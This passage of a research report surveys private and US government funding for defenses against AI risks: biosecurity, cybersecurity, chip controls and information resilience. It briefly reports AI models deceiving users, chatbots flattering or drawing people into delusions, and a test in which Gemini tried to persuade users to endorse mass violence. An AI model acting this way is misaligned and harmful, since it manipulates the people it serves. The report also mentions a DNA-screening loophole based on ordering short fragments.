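Model safety concerns whether AI systems are truthful, reliable and aligned with what people intend. AI companies already spend heavily on it. The foundation wants to add independent bodies that evaluate models, public infrastructure for checking that models are safe in use, and alignment research that benefits the whole field. This money counts as general AI safety funding. It could still reduce the danger from persuasion, since Zaremba warns of models that deceive people, but making one company's model more honest won't stop propagandists from using another company's model.

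The foundation chose young people because they often adopt new technology first and families and schools have little evidence to guide them. It will begin with independent research on how AI affects learning, development and human connection. It hopes the results will shape safety standards, the design of AI products, and decisions by schools and parents.

Some of this research might count as information resilience. A study of whether chatbots flatter teenagers into false beliefs would, but a study of whether they help with algebra would not. In December 2025, OpenAI faced several lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide or created harmful delusions in people with no history of mental illness. When a chatbot draws someone into a delusion, it changes their beliefs in a private conversation that fact-checkers and investigators can't see. Research on how that happens would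 also help counter deliberate manipulation. But Zaremba doesn't mention delusions or manipulation when he describes the work on young people, so most of it probably falls outside all three columns.

### No area for public debate

The risks Zaremba describes do not include propaganda, deepfakes or mass persuasion. This omission is more noticeable because Zaremba lists the printing press and the internet beside fire and electricity as technologies that reshaped society, but draws lessons about resilience only from fire and electricity. Printing and the internet changed how people find out what is true, so they would be the more obvious precedents for defending public debate.

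Zaremba doesn't explain the choice. One possible reason is that the benefits of information defenses are hard to measure, but so are those of research on how AI affects human connection. The foundation may also want to avoid paying for criticism of OpenAI's products. That is hard to rule out, but the foundation chose to support independent model evaluations and research on young people, both of which could also embarrass the company.

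The omission may be temporary. The foundation plans "to expand to other areas over time", and it added cybersecurity within about three months of Taylor's list. But it currently has no application route for AI safety work, so a group that studies manipulation can't submit a proposal to find out whether the foundation would support it.

### The missing list of grants

As of November 1, 2026, the foundation had not published a list of its resilience grants, about five months after it described them as nearly final. A few days later, the ten latest posts on its news page included announcements about city services, farming, health data and community groups, but none about resilience grants. The December reports on the foundation's wealth and total giving do not list the grants either.

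The foundation has been more open about its other programs. Mahajan and Trefethen name recipients of the health data grants, such as OpenADMET, which will build public datasets to help predict how the body absorbs drugs. The foundation also published all 163 recipients of its 2026 community fund. It may have disclosed less about resilience because some biosecurity or cybersecurity grants are sensitive, or because the staff have not had time to prepare an announcement. Manifund could find only three people publicly named as working on resilience, and in August the foundation described the team as "still small".

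Without a list, nobody outside the foundation can say how it divided the $130 million. Biology and cybersecurity may have received almost all of it, or most may have gone to model safety. An equal split among the four areas would give biology and cybersecurity $65 million together, but there is no evidence of one. Information resilience could have received a little through research on young people or tests of whether models deceive their users. The whole sum therefore has to be counted as a single commitment, without dividing it between chokepoint defenses and information resilience.

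### Journalism and literacy in the People-First AI Fund

The foundation's most visible support for information resilience comes from the People-First AI Fund, which is separate from the resilience program. In December 2025, the fund awarded $40.5 million to 208 nonprofits. This was almost all of the foundation's grantmaking for the year, which it reported as about $41 million in its tax filing.

The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the fund invited projects on AI literacy, civic life and economic opportunity. More than 3,000 nonprofits applied, and the winners included journalism organizations, dance companies and community groups. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) mentions recipients that work on AI literacy, job training for young people and mental health support for veterans. A youth orchestra organization in Pittsburgh received $90,000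 and proposed to explore two apps. One would record rehearsals and match the conductor's comments to the music, which might help the players but has nothing to do with recognizing false claims.

The average grant was about $195,000. If between a tenth and a third of the recipients work on journalism, literacy or civic information, and their grants were of average size, they received $4 million to $13.5 million in total. Two of the fund's three themes are relevant, which could suggest a larger share, but the fund applied its themes loosely, as the orchestra grant shows. This estimate excludes the first fund's remaining $9.5 million, which came in a later round announced in the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.

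The grants are unrestricted, so knowing the exact total for these groups would reveal little about how they spent the money. AI literacy is also a loose term. It can include teaching people to doubt a chatbot's answers, which is information resilience, but also teaching them to write grant applications with a chatbot, which is not. The second kind of class could even leave people more exposed to AI persuasion if they came to rely on the chatbot for advice.

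The second fund, whose recipients the foundation announced in October 2026, gives journalism a more definite place by making community journalism and media one of its three priorities, along with support services and the arts. If the $50 million were divided equally among them, journalism would get about $17 million. One recipient, Honolulu Civil Beat, uses AI to make records of Hawaii's legislature easier to search. Other money goes to organizations that support many newsrooms, such as the American Journalism Project and the Colorado News Collaborative, which connects 200 local news organizations. If these organizations received larger grants than a single newsroom would, journalism's share could be more than a third.

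On these assumptions, the fund gave roughly $20 million to $30 million to journalism, literacy and civic information across the two rounds. That is at least twice what Coefficient planned to spend on its forecasting and reasoning call. But the money belongs only in the broad count, because the fund's stated purpose is to help nonprofits explore and shape the use of AI, not to protect the public from AI manipulation.

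## Smaller AI safety funders and public-interest foundations

The OpenAI Foundation supports both AI safety and community journalism, but few other private funders do. Some funders took up AI because they feared a catastrophe, and mostly pay for technical research and policy work. Others came to AI through long-standing programs on democracy, education, culture and workers' rights. The two groups hardly overlap, and none of the 12 organizations in the first grant round of Humanity AI, a coalition of public-interest foundations, appears on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's published grant list for 2025. How neglected information resilience looks depends on which group of funders one counts.

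### Funders worried about catastrophe

Apart from Coefficient Giving, five funders show how the first group spends its money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organizes grants mainly on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs several funds. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit. Schmidt Sciences is the science foundation of Wendy Schmidt and her husband, Eric, a former head of Google. Founders Pledge, which helped launch IBBIS, advises entrepreneurs. Most of the totals below come from Manifund.

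| Funder | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | more than $60 million | no current target |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34 million | $63 million |
| Macroscopic | about $30 million | up to $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences, AI safety only | $10 million | about $20 million |
| Founders Pledge, AI grants from its catastrophic risk fund | no published total | more than $1 million by June |

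The first four total about $134 million for 2025, but their figures are not strictly comparable. SFF's figures are recommendations. Longview mostly directs other people's money, and it has taken down a page that gave a goal of $200 million for 2026. Macroscopic's figures include other causes, such as animal welfare, and the Schmidt figure for 2026 is Manifund's estimate. The evidence for Founders Pledge in 2025 is weak. Kindora's *Founders Pledge Inc*, an entry in a grants database, lists about $3.4 million to four organizations that work on AI safety, but gives the purpose only as "charitable activities".

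### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round

SFF's evaluators estimate how much good each additional dollar to each applicant would do, and Tallinn decides how far to defer to each evaluator. Software combines the estimates into a set of grants, without a set budget for each cause, and Tallinn can adjust the result. In 2025 this process produced $34.33 million in recommendations, including about $9.7 million in matching pledges, which pay out only if the recipient raises money elsewhere.

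To estimate how the round divided by cause, an outside analyst reviewed the websites of 89 recommended organizations and assigned each to one or two causes, based on its work over the previous two years. The low estimate for each cause counted only grants to organizations that clearly worked mainly on it. The high estimate added the full grant of every organization that did some work on it. The two estimates averaged $29.4 million for AI (86% of the round) and $2.6 million for biosecurity (a little over 7%). The rest went to forecasting, longevity, fertility and other causes.

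The low and high estimates for AI differ by only $2.5 million, but the analyst had no category for information, so a grant to train reporters who cover AI would count as AI spending, along with alignment research. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists individual grants, which make the split easier to see. SecureDNA, the free screening service, was to receive $1.5 million and SecureBio $754,000, which together exactly match the analyst's low estimate for biosecurity. On the information side, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism was to receive $783,000 and the forecasting platform Metaculus $750,000. Their total of $1.53 million is almost the same as SecureDNA's grant.

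A more generous count would add $468,000 for the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against technology that exploits its users, and $195,000 for the AI & Democracy Foundation. This would bring information work to about $2.2 million, or 6% of the round, nearly as much as biosecurity. Both organizations probably do more policy work than information work, so the lower figure is safer. By either count, SFF gave little to information work in 2025 because so much went to general AI safety, which also left little for chokepoint defenses.

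The same applicants could also have received quite different sums with a different panel of evaluators. The AI & Democracy Foundation's whole grant came from three evaluators on a track concerned with fairness, while SecureDNA got nearly all of its money from the main track.

SFF's total almost doubled in 2026, but Tallinn's share was $34.1 million, about the same as the year before. The growth came from Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, so it does little to reduce the field's dependence on one fortune. SFF also added smaller rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, but none for information resilience. Tallinn's published priorities lean toward points of control, such as certification of data centers, off-switches and controls built into AI hardware. They also include labeling requirements, which could help people recognize AI-made content.

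### What the other funders disclose

Longview Philanthropy keeps most details of how it divides its funding private. According to its *Frontier AI Fund*, the fund raised $20 million in its first nine months and paid $11.1 million to 18 organizations. Longview offers the full report only to people considering a donation of more than $100,000. In a public account of its 2025 work, it highlighted advocacy on US policy, research on whether AI systems can be sentient, and hardware-enabled mechanisms. Those mechanisms are chip features that could help enforce limits on how the chips are used, so they belong with the chokepoint defenses. The account does not list persuasion as a priority. The Frontier AI Fund pays for communications meant to influence how companies and governments handle AI, which is general AI safety spending.

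Macroscopic Ventures is more interesting here because it gives to AI and also has a "reason & democracy" program, for which it does not publish a sum. It also describes a program to reduce the risks from fanatical ideologies and malevolent people, which may be the same work under another heading. Fanatical movements grow by persuading and recruiting, so this is closer to the persuasion route than anything Longview lists. In AI, though, Macroscopic seems to favor keeping dangerous tools away from fanatics. *Macroscopic Ventures*, on the EA Forum, gives compute governance and information security as examples of how it tries to prevent catastrophic misuse.

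It is also working with the Astralis Foundation, a European funder, on a call for proposals worth about $10 million. The foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) is about how countries other than the United States and China could use their position, including their place in the chip supply chain, to make AI safer.

Schmidt Sciences is the easiest to classify because its 2025 funding and 2026 calls were all for general AI safety. The 2025 money went to 27 research projects. The three 2026 calls covered the science of trustworthy AI, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and the safety of systems in which many AI agents interact. By November 1, it had announced no winners from those calls.

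### Humanity AI

Ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and Omidyar Network, launched Humanity AI in October 2025 with a pledge of $500 million over five years. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) describes their aim as reducing AI developers' control over the technology's future. The coalition's five chosen areas are democracy, education, humanities and culture, labor and the economy, and security.

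The first pooled grants came in May 2026. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* shows that only $8 million of that total had recipients. Ten organizations received $500,000 each, and $3 million went to AI Civics, a project that the research institute Data & Society leads with the Digital Public Library of America. The coalition set aside the remaining $10 million for an open call.

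Of the ten $500,000 grants, only the Pulitzer Center's clearly supports information resilience. The center will use it to connect and equip journalists around the world who report on AI. The Council on Foreign Relations will use its grant partly to promote informed public discussion. The other eight organizations work mainly on subjects such as workers' interests, civil rights, corporate accountability, cultural memory and higher education.

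AI Civics is harder to classify, but it is closer to AI governance than to information resilience. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) describes it as a way to advance public education, literacy and community decision-making about AI, starting with meetings in libraries. The project's main question is how communities can have a voice in how others build and use AI, though people who attend may well also learn to doubt what a chatbot tells them.

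Information resilience therefore received between $500,000 and $4 million, or 6% to 50% of the money with a recipient, depending on whether AI Civics and the Council on Foreign Relations count.

The open call will probably lower information resilience's share. Humanity AI (2026) limited the call to education, labor and the economy, and the humanities, arts and culture, leaving out democracy and security. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) also excludes AI literacy projects, but the term there refers to lessons in using AI tools, which would not count as information resilience anyway. A student group that wanted to study how chatbots mislead teenagers might still qualify under education if it did more than research. If none of the call's $10 million goes to information resilience, the share of the full $18 million will be between 3% and 22%.

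Members of the coalition also make grants of their own. MacArthur Foundation's *10 million to advance AI by and for people* lists eight that support Humanity AI's goals. The Pulitzer Center gets $1 million for its network of reporters who investigate AI, and Data & Society gets $500,000 for work on civic engagement and public conversations about AI. Information resilience therefore gets 10 to 15% of the $10 million, depending on whether the Data & Society grant is counted. The larger grants, of $2 million each, go to AI Now for work on national security, the Brookings Institution for policy advice and the London School of Economics for a forum on AI and social science. It isn't clear whether grants like these count toward the $500 million.

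### Larger budgets for democracy and the press

The Ford Foundation may soon spend far more on information than Humanity AI does. In October 2026, the foundation, which has an $18 billion endowment, announced that it would reorganize its giving around democracy (Pollard 2026, *The Ford Foundation, one of the world's largest grantmakers, will throw more*, Associated Press). One of its seven new programs is for "trustworthy information". Ford has not announced budgets and will describe the programs during 2027. As a rough illustration, if it spent 5% of its endowment a year and divided the money equally among the seven programs, the information program would get almost $130 million a year, about as much as the combined 2025 total for Longview, SFF, Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences' AI safety grants.

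Nearly all of Ford's money would enter only the broad count, since Ford aims to resist authoritarianism and inequality rather than AI. A foundation's general concern for democracy is weak evidence of how much it spends on information. MacArthur Foundation's *Committing $100 Million to Protect Democracy* (2026) lists elections, voting rights, civic freedoms and the rule of law, but not journalism, as the purposes of its first grants. Large budgets for "AI" can also mislead. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave more than $75 million in 2025 to promote AI for public purposes, but the examples in Devex's *McGovern Foundation’s AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (2025) include advice for small farmers and forecasts for humanitarian medicine.

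Democracy funders don't consider their field well funded. Reynolds and Salas-Castro write in *The Power of Freedom Philanthropy* (2026) that less than 1% of philanthropy goes to democratic freedoms. But Coefficient's chief executive considers democracy less neglected than other causes. Both can be right, because a small share of all philanthropy may still exceed total spending on AI safety.

A Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement will spend $10 million on coverage of AI, according to Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*. This is more than six times what SFF recommended for Tarbell and Metaculus together. The money belongs in the narrow count as information resilience if the newsrooms choose their own stories, but it is general AI safety spending if it pays for a particular view of AI.

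### Small programs for reasoning with AI

A few programs, which aim to build AI tools that help people think, fit neither group well. The Cosmos Institute, which promotes human autonomy in the use of AI, ran a grant round with FIRE, an American free speech organization. *Project Grants, AI and Truth-Seeking*, a listing of the round, gives a combined total of $1 million in cash and computing credits. Typical grants were $1,000 to $10,000, enough for someone to build a prototype in 90 days. The organizers wanted systems that protect free expression, let people contest ideas openly or challenge a user's thinking. The institute's *Cosmos Grants are back!* argues that such projects are often too early for research funders and too unprofitable for AI companies.

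The Future of Life Foundation, an incubator with ties to the Future of Life Institute, ran a fellowship in 2025 on AI for human reasoning. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, one of the people involved wrote that several fellows were continuing their projects, often with the foundation's support, but that the foundation had not decided whether to hold another fellowship. When asked whether people would trust the underlying AI models not to be subtly biased, the same person replied that developers could fix some problems along the way by changing models or prompts. A later commenter wrote that even a perfectly fair tool might look left-wing to half of its intended users and right-wing to the other half, and therefore suggested building a new model with fully public training data. Such a model would probably cost far more than any of these programs has available.

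Ought, a nonprofit that has developed AI tools for reasoning, sponsors the new Epistemics Fund, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*. Applicants also enter the general round of Lightcone Commons, a platform where several donors share the cost of grants. Its first round should total about $45 million. The application page gives no amount for the Epistemics Fund, so the fund adds nothing to the totals yet.

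### Grants against manipulation by AI

Among the smaller AI safety funders, identifiable information grants for 2025 come to at most $2.2 million, less than 2% of the $134 million total. The true share could be higher, because Longview and Macroscopic disclose so little. Among the public-interest foundations, information is one of Ford's seven programs and may account for half of the money Humanity AI has awarded. Information work therefore appears almost absent from a comparison that leaves out Ford and its allies, even though they fund a good deal of it.

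But very little of the second group's money would help people resist manipulation by an AI system. Reporters with a Pulitzer Center grant may expose a company whose chatbot deceives people, and a library meeting may make some visitors more skeptical, but neither is designed mainly to protect people from manipulation. Mozilla Foundation's *Democracy x AI Cohort* addresses the threat directly but is small, offering $1 million in awards for technology that strengthens self-government. The foundation mentions AI-driven propaganda as a danger and detecting disinformation as one possible use of the money, alongside tools for civic participation and digital rights.

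The clearest case of spending on AI manipulation comes from the first group. In the first half of 2026, Founders Pledge gave $700,000 of its roughly $1.2 million in AI grants to two organizations that test whether models will manipulate people: $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research (Founders Pledge, *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026*, 2026). Both are preparing tests for the EU AI Office, which gained the power to enforce rules on advanced AI in August but lacked the staff to develop such tests itself. Because the grants are specifically for work on manipulation, they can go in both the information column and the narrow count.

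An earlier FAR.AI test found that Google's Gemini would try to talk users into endorsing mass violence, even though it refused when asked directly for the same thing. FAR.AI told Google, which responded by developing its own manipulation tests and cutting Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge says Google was the only major developer whose safety framework formally tracked a model's ability to manipulate people.

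## The United States government

Private funders give hundreds of millions of dollars a year to the defenses compared here. The US government spends billions, but nearly all of it goes to physical and technical defenses, and very little of that is specifically for AI. Since early 2025, the government has also canceled grants for misinformation research and closed most of the offices that tracked foreign propaganda.

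Fiscal year 2026 ended on September 30, 2026, and Congress has not yet passed full 2027 budgets for the agencies below. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the last five of its draft spending bills only in mid-November. A stopgap law keeps the agencies open until December 11, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would extend it to March 19, 2027. The 2026 column therefore shows the latest budgets Congress has enacted, and the 2027 column shows what the White House requested in April.

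| Agency | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | $2,873 million | $2,605 million | $2,487 million |
| Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) | $3,635 million | $3,693 million | $3,337 million |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | $191 million | $235 million | $450 million |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | no separate figure | $10 million | $28 million |

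The CISA figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026). Those for ASPR, the health department's main biodefense agency, come from ASPR (2026) and ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request*. *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) gives the two later figures for BIS, which enforces export controls on advanced chips. The 2025 BIS figure is calculated from the increase reported in Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025).

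### Cybersecurity

CISA protects the networks of civilian federal agencies and helps states, utilities and hospitals protect theirs. News reports differed on how much the White House wants to cut from its budget in 2027. CyberScoop found both $707 million and $361 million in budget documents, while Cybersecurity Dive reported $386 million, probably because each figure uses a different baseline. The White House published its request 27 days before Congress settled CISA's 2026 budget, so nobody could yet compare it with the final amount. The proposed cut is $386 million from the 2025 level, but $118 million, or 4.5%, from the 2026 budget that Congress later enacted.

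Congress has already scaled back one such request. According to Government Executive (2026), the White House wanted to cut CISA's budget by about $490 million the year before, but the agency lost $268 million.

CISA's staff has shrunk much faster than its budget. The number of employees fell by about a third, from 3,395 in September 2024 to 2,285 in March 2026, while the budget fell by 9% between 2025 and 2026. CISA now has fewer people than even the 2027 budget request would pay for. Some of the requested money would pay for work unrelated to hacking, because the White House wants CISA to take over research on weapons of mass destruction from an office that Congress broke up in 2026.

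Most of CISA's work is diffuse protection. Its specialists try to break into infrastructure operators' networks to find weaknesses before an attacker does. The request would cut that program by about 60%, or roughly 240 tests a year. It would also remove 71 of the field advisers who help local governments and utilities. But a program that monitors federal networks would get $66 million more for equipment. The White House seems to want CISA to concentrate on the government's own systems and leave other organizations to protect themselves.

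CISA's budget is only part of federal spending on cybersecurity. GovWin IQ's *Civilian Agency Cybersecurity Budgets Vary Widely in the FY 2027 Budget* (2026) puts the total for all civilian departments at $12.2 billion in the 2027 request. That sum belongs in the broad count, but it presumably includes much of CISA's budget, so adding the two would count some money twice. Much of the total pays for ordinary upkeep, such as replacing old equipment and managing passwords, that any large organization would need even without AI.

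### Biodefense

ASPR develops, buys and stores medical supplies for emergencies. In 2026, about $1.05 billion of its budget went to the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies to develop vaccines, drugs and tests. Another $850 million went to Project BioShield, which buys finished products against threats such as anthrax, and $1 billion to the national stockpile. None of these main budget lines funds a chokepoint defense, because they all protect people after a pathogen has begun to spread and do nothing to stop someone from making one.

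The White House asked for about 10% less for ASPR in 2027. BARDA would lose $396 million, although about $105 million of that would move to a new line for staff costs. The "Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense" line would grow from $10 million to $327 million, but the increase appears to be mainly for making medicines in the United States and storing their ingredients. This spending could help in a pandemic, but it is also trade policy. Excluding that line, ASPR's budget would fall by about $670 million, or 18%.

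CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports that the agencies proposed $33.2 billion for BARDA over three years, about six times what it would receive if funding stayed at the 2026 level. The proposal shows what specialists want, so it is weak evidence of what Congress will pay.

ASPR's total also leaves out biodefense at other agencies, including research at the National Institutes of Health and the military. The Department of Homeland Security had an $84 million program for detecting biological attacks, which Congress moved to the disaster agency FEMA in 2026. The $3.7 billion is therefore a minimum for the broad count. ASPR's budget predates current worries about AI, and nearly all of it would make sense without them.

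### Chip controls

Of the three large agencies, only BIS has a growing budget, and it is the one that most clearly guards a chokepoint. It decides who may export sensitive technology and investigates illegal exports. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026), the head of the agency, told Congress that the enforcement unit has $122 million and 299 positions, and asked for $301 million and 669 positions. The number of enforcement officials stationed abroad would rise from 25 to 65, which matters because smugglers often send chips through a third country. In one case, prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers worth billions of dollars through Southeast Asia.

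Congress seems willing to pay for most of this. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* gives BIS $414 million, and the House draft also contains an increase.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Kessler's figures give this some support, since BIS imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, well above its budget for that year. But most of such sums come from a few large cases. The largest that Kessler mentions, a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, concerned chipmaking equipment, not AI chips. DNA screening and media literacy have no comparable source of revenue, which gives chip controls an advantage when budgets are tight.

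BIS publishes no separate figure for AI chips. Its $122 million for enforcement is a rough upper limit for 2026, because the same agents also pursue illegal exports of car software and many other goods. The total BIS budget is a worse measure because it also funds investigations that lead to tariffs on steel and lumber.

In January 2026, the government began judging license applications for some advanced chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). With more agents, BIS may become better at stopping smugglers while also letting more chips through legally.

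### How much of the money responds to AI

CAISI is the only one of the four bodies that exists because of AI. It belongs to NIST, the standards agency, and tests what advanced models can do. Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research in 2026, including $10 million for CAISI, according to a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives a slightly higher base of $11 million and explains what the extra $17 million in the request would fund. CAISI would test commercial models for cybersecurity, chemical, and biological threats, study the most advanced Chinese models, and assess how fast AI is improving, but the update does not list persuasion as part of this work.

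The narrow count includes CAISI's funding because testing models for dangerous abilities is clearly a response to AI risk. The funding goes in the general AI safety column, as it does for other evaluation work. But even CAISI has mixed motives, because NIST also wants the center to speed up AI innovation and help American companies dominate the market.

Chip controls are harder to classify. Another letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation supports the BIS increase because of competition over AI, and Kessler's testimony has "the AI Arms Race" in its title. But the stated aim is to keep valuable technology away from China and other rivals, which a government could want even if it thought AI was perfectly safe. BIS funding therefore belongs only in the broad count. Someone who regards a Chinese lead in AI as a catastrophic risk in itself would add up to $122 million to the narrow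 count, which would make the federal government one of the largest funders of chokepoint defenses against AI.

The funding totals for CISA and ASPR do not separate AI from other threats, since most of their defenses work against both. Their funding for AI threats specifically is probably small, but there is no reliable figure.

### Screening rules without a budget

DNA synthesis screening is the chokepoint where AI has most visibly influenced federal policy, but it hardly appears in the budget. Epstein and colleagues trace the rules from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a requirement for federally funded researchers under President Joe Biden. In January 2025, President Donald Trump rescinded the Biden order on AI that had led to the requirement. In May, he told the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to revise or replace the screening framework within 90 days. Ossoff (2026), a Democratic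 senator, complained in a letter to OSTP that more than 400 days had passed and nobody could tell whether a new version existed. The replacement came on November 5, 2026, about 15 months late.

During the delay, researchers and suppliers did not know what the government would require. Suppliers that already screened orders could continue, but anyone hoping to avoid the expense had a good reason to wait.

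The policy also covers benchtop machines that let laboratories make their own DNA. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) relays comments that three biosecurity experts made to *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt, whose team ordered the influenza fragments described earlier, also welcomed the policy but pointed out that suppliers must check only sequences of at least 50 base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, so an attacker could order many shorter pieces from different companies and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins was concerned about machines that laboratories already own. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace old machines but does not require it.

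No published budget line shows what enforcement will cost. NIST has to do much of the work, and Endy doubted it would have the money to do so much so quickly. The White House's 2027 request would cut NIST's laboratory programs by 14%, from $844 million to $729 million, and the House version is slightly lower. OSTP, which had to write the policy, has a total budget of $8 million a year, according to the House Science Committee (2026). Esvelt expects the policy to create a great deal of work for university biosafety officers, so universities will also bear part of the cost.

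A broader law would need its own enforcement budget. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by all gene synthesis providers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). NTI argues that Congress could use it to cover privately funded buyers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds unusual bipartisan agreement on screening, as well as industry support, but warns that gridlock could still stop a bill. Hopkins also expects American rules to spread because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to follow them. If so, a small federal budget could improve screening in many countries, and the amount spent would be a poor measure of the protection it provides.

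Gronvall regards screening as necessary but would put more money into vaccines and hospitals. The 2027 request would instead abolish ASPR's $240 million program for preparing hospitals for emergencies.

### The closure of counter-influence offices

The federal government never spent much on counter-influence work. Before 2025, several small offices shared the job, and most of them looked for campaigns by Russia, China and Iran.

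| Unit | Last known size | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Global Engagement Center, State Department | about $61 million a year and 120 staff | Congress let its authority expire in December 2024 |
| Its successor at the State Department | more than $50 million a year, by the department's account | Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed it in April 2025 |
| Foreign Influence Task Force, FBI | about 80 agents in 2022, by one journalist's account | Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it in February 2025 |
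| Foreign Malign Influence Center, intelligence community | classified | Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard began to dissolve it in August 2025 |
| Election security program, CISA | 14 positions | The White House asked Congress to end it in 2027 |

The Global Engagement Center exposed foreign propaganda aimed at audiences abroad and supported groups that did the same. Republicans in Congress accused it of financing organizations that rated the reliability of American news outlets, ratings that could cost conservative outlets advertising revenue. The center closed as a result, before Trump returned to office. The State Department moved some of its staff and work to a smaller office called Counter Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference. Rubio later closed that office too, arguing that it had helped to silence Americans. The two offices' budgets covered largely the same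 operation, so they should not be added together.

The FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force investigated covert foreign campaigns and warned social media companies about accounts it had traced to foreign governments. It had no separate line in the bureau's published budget. Matt Taibbi, a journalist who had access to Twitter's internal files and was very critical of the task force, reported that it had 80 agents. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it on her first day in office to free resources for other priorities and prevent what she called "weaponization".

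The Foreign Malign Influence Center brought together what intelligence agencies knew about foreign influence campaigns. Gabbard considered it redundant and said the previous administration had used it to justify suppressing speech. Her plan moved its main functions, and those of centers for biosecurity and cyber threats, to other intelligence offices, so it also affected work on the physical and technical routes. Some of the analysts may still follow foreign influence in their new offices, but outsiders cannot estimate how much of this work continues.

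CISA's retreat began in February 2025, when it placed on leave 17 employees who had worked on elections. Cybersecurity Dive traces conservative anger at the election program to 2020, when CISA worked with technology companies against false claims about the vote. The program also helped election offices secure their computers, which is closer to ordinary cyber defense, so ending it would remove both kinds of help.

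### Protecting speech

The administration gives roughly the same reason for all of these decisions. It believes officials used the fight against "misinformation" to pressure companies into removing lawful opinions, particularly about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Trump signed an order against federal censorship on his first day back in office. According to the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary*, the House spending bill that would strengthen BIS also refers to that order.

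The concern has some basis. Government officials did contact social media companies about posts they wanted removed, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill may find such a request hard to refuse. Two states and several social media users sued. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that they had not shown they were entitled to sue, so it did not decide whether the officials had violated the Constitution.

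The same reason explains the cuts at CISA much less convincingly. In its 2027 budget, quoted by MeriTalk, the White House claims that CISA was "more focused on censorship" than on protecting critical systems. But whatever one thinks of CISA's conduct in 2020, its election program accounts for only 14 of the 867 positions that the request would eliminate. The others include 223 in a program that inspected chemical plants and 63 in bomb prevention and school safety.

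The government could have chosen a narrower remedy by prohibiting officials from asking companies to remove posts by Americans, while continuing to identify foreign campaigns and publish the evidence. Publishing evidence removes no posts and lets people judge for themselves. Officials would still decide which claims to call foreign propaganda, and might choose them to embarrass their opponents. That risk is a reason for careful rules and outside oversight, but it exists in most intelligence work.

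### The canceled research grants

In April 2025, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which finances much of the country's academic research, canceled about 430 grants worth $328 million. That is the largest published figure for cuts to misinformation research, but it greatly overstates them. Nextgov/FCW obtained a spreadsheet of the grants and reported on it in *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education*. Many of the grants aimed to help women, minorities or poorer students enter science. Nearly two dozen dealt with disinformation, election security, the protection of computer-controlled machinery, or a scholarship program for cybersecurity students, and several of those subjects belong on the chokepoint side.

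To isolate the relevant share, the reporter of Indicator's *NSF cuts millions in committed support for misinformation research* searched NSF's database and found 136 grants, worth $93.9 million, that the decision could have affected. The reporter wrote to each grant's lead researcher and, from 28 replies and some public posts, confirmed that NSF had canceled at least 25 grants worth $24.5 million. Most of that money was already gone, so NSF could take back only about $7.5 million.

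Because only a fifth of the researchers had answered, Indicator multiplied the $7.5 million by four or five and estimated a loss of around $30 million. This is probably too high, because researchers who had just lost a grant had more reason to answer than those who had not. If NSF had canceled all 136 grants with the same proportion of the money unspent, the loss would have been about $29 million. The true figure for these grants is therefore between $7.5 million and $29 million.

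The choice of which grants to cancel also seems to have been careless. One canceled project mentioned misinformation in its summary but was developing lessons about AI. At least two others were developing ways to confirm that a photograph or video is authentic, a defense that becomes more valuable as AI forgeries improve.

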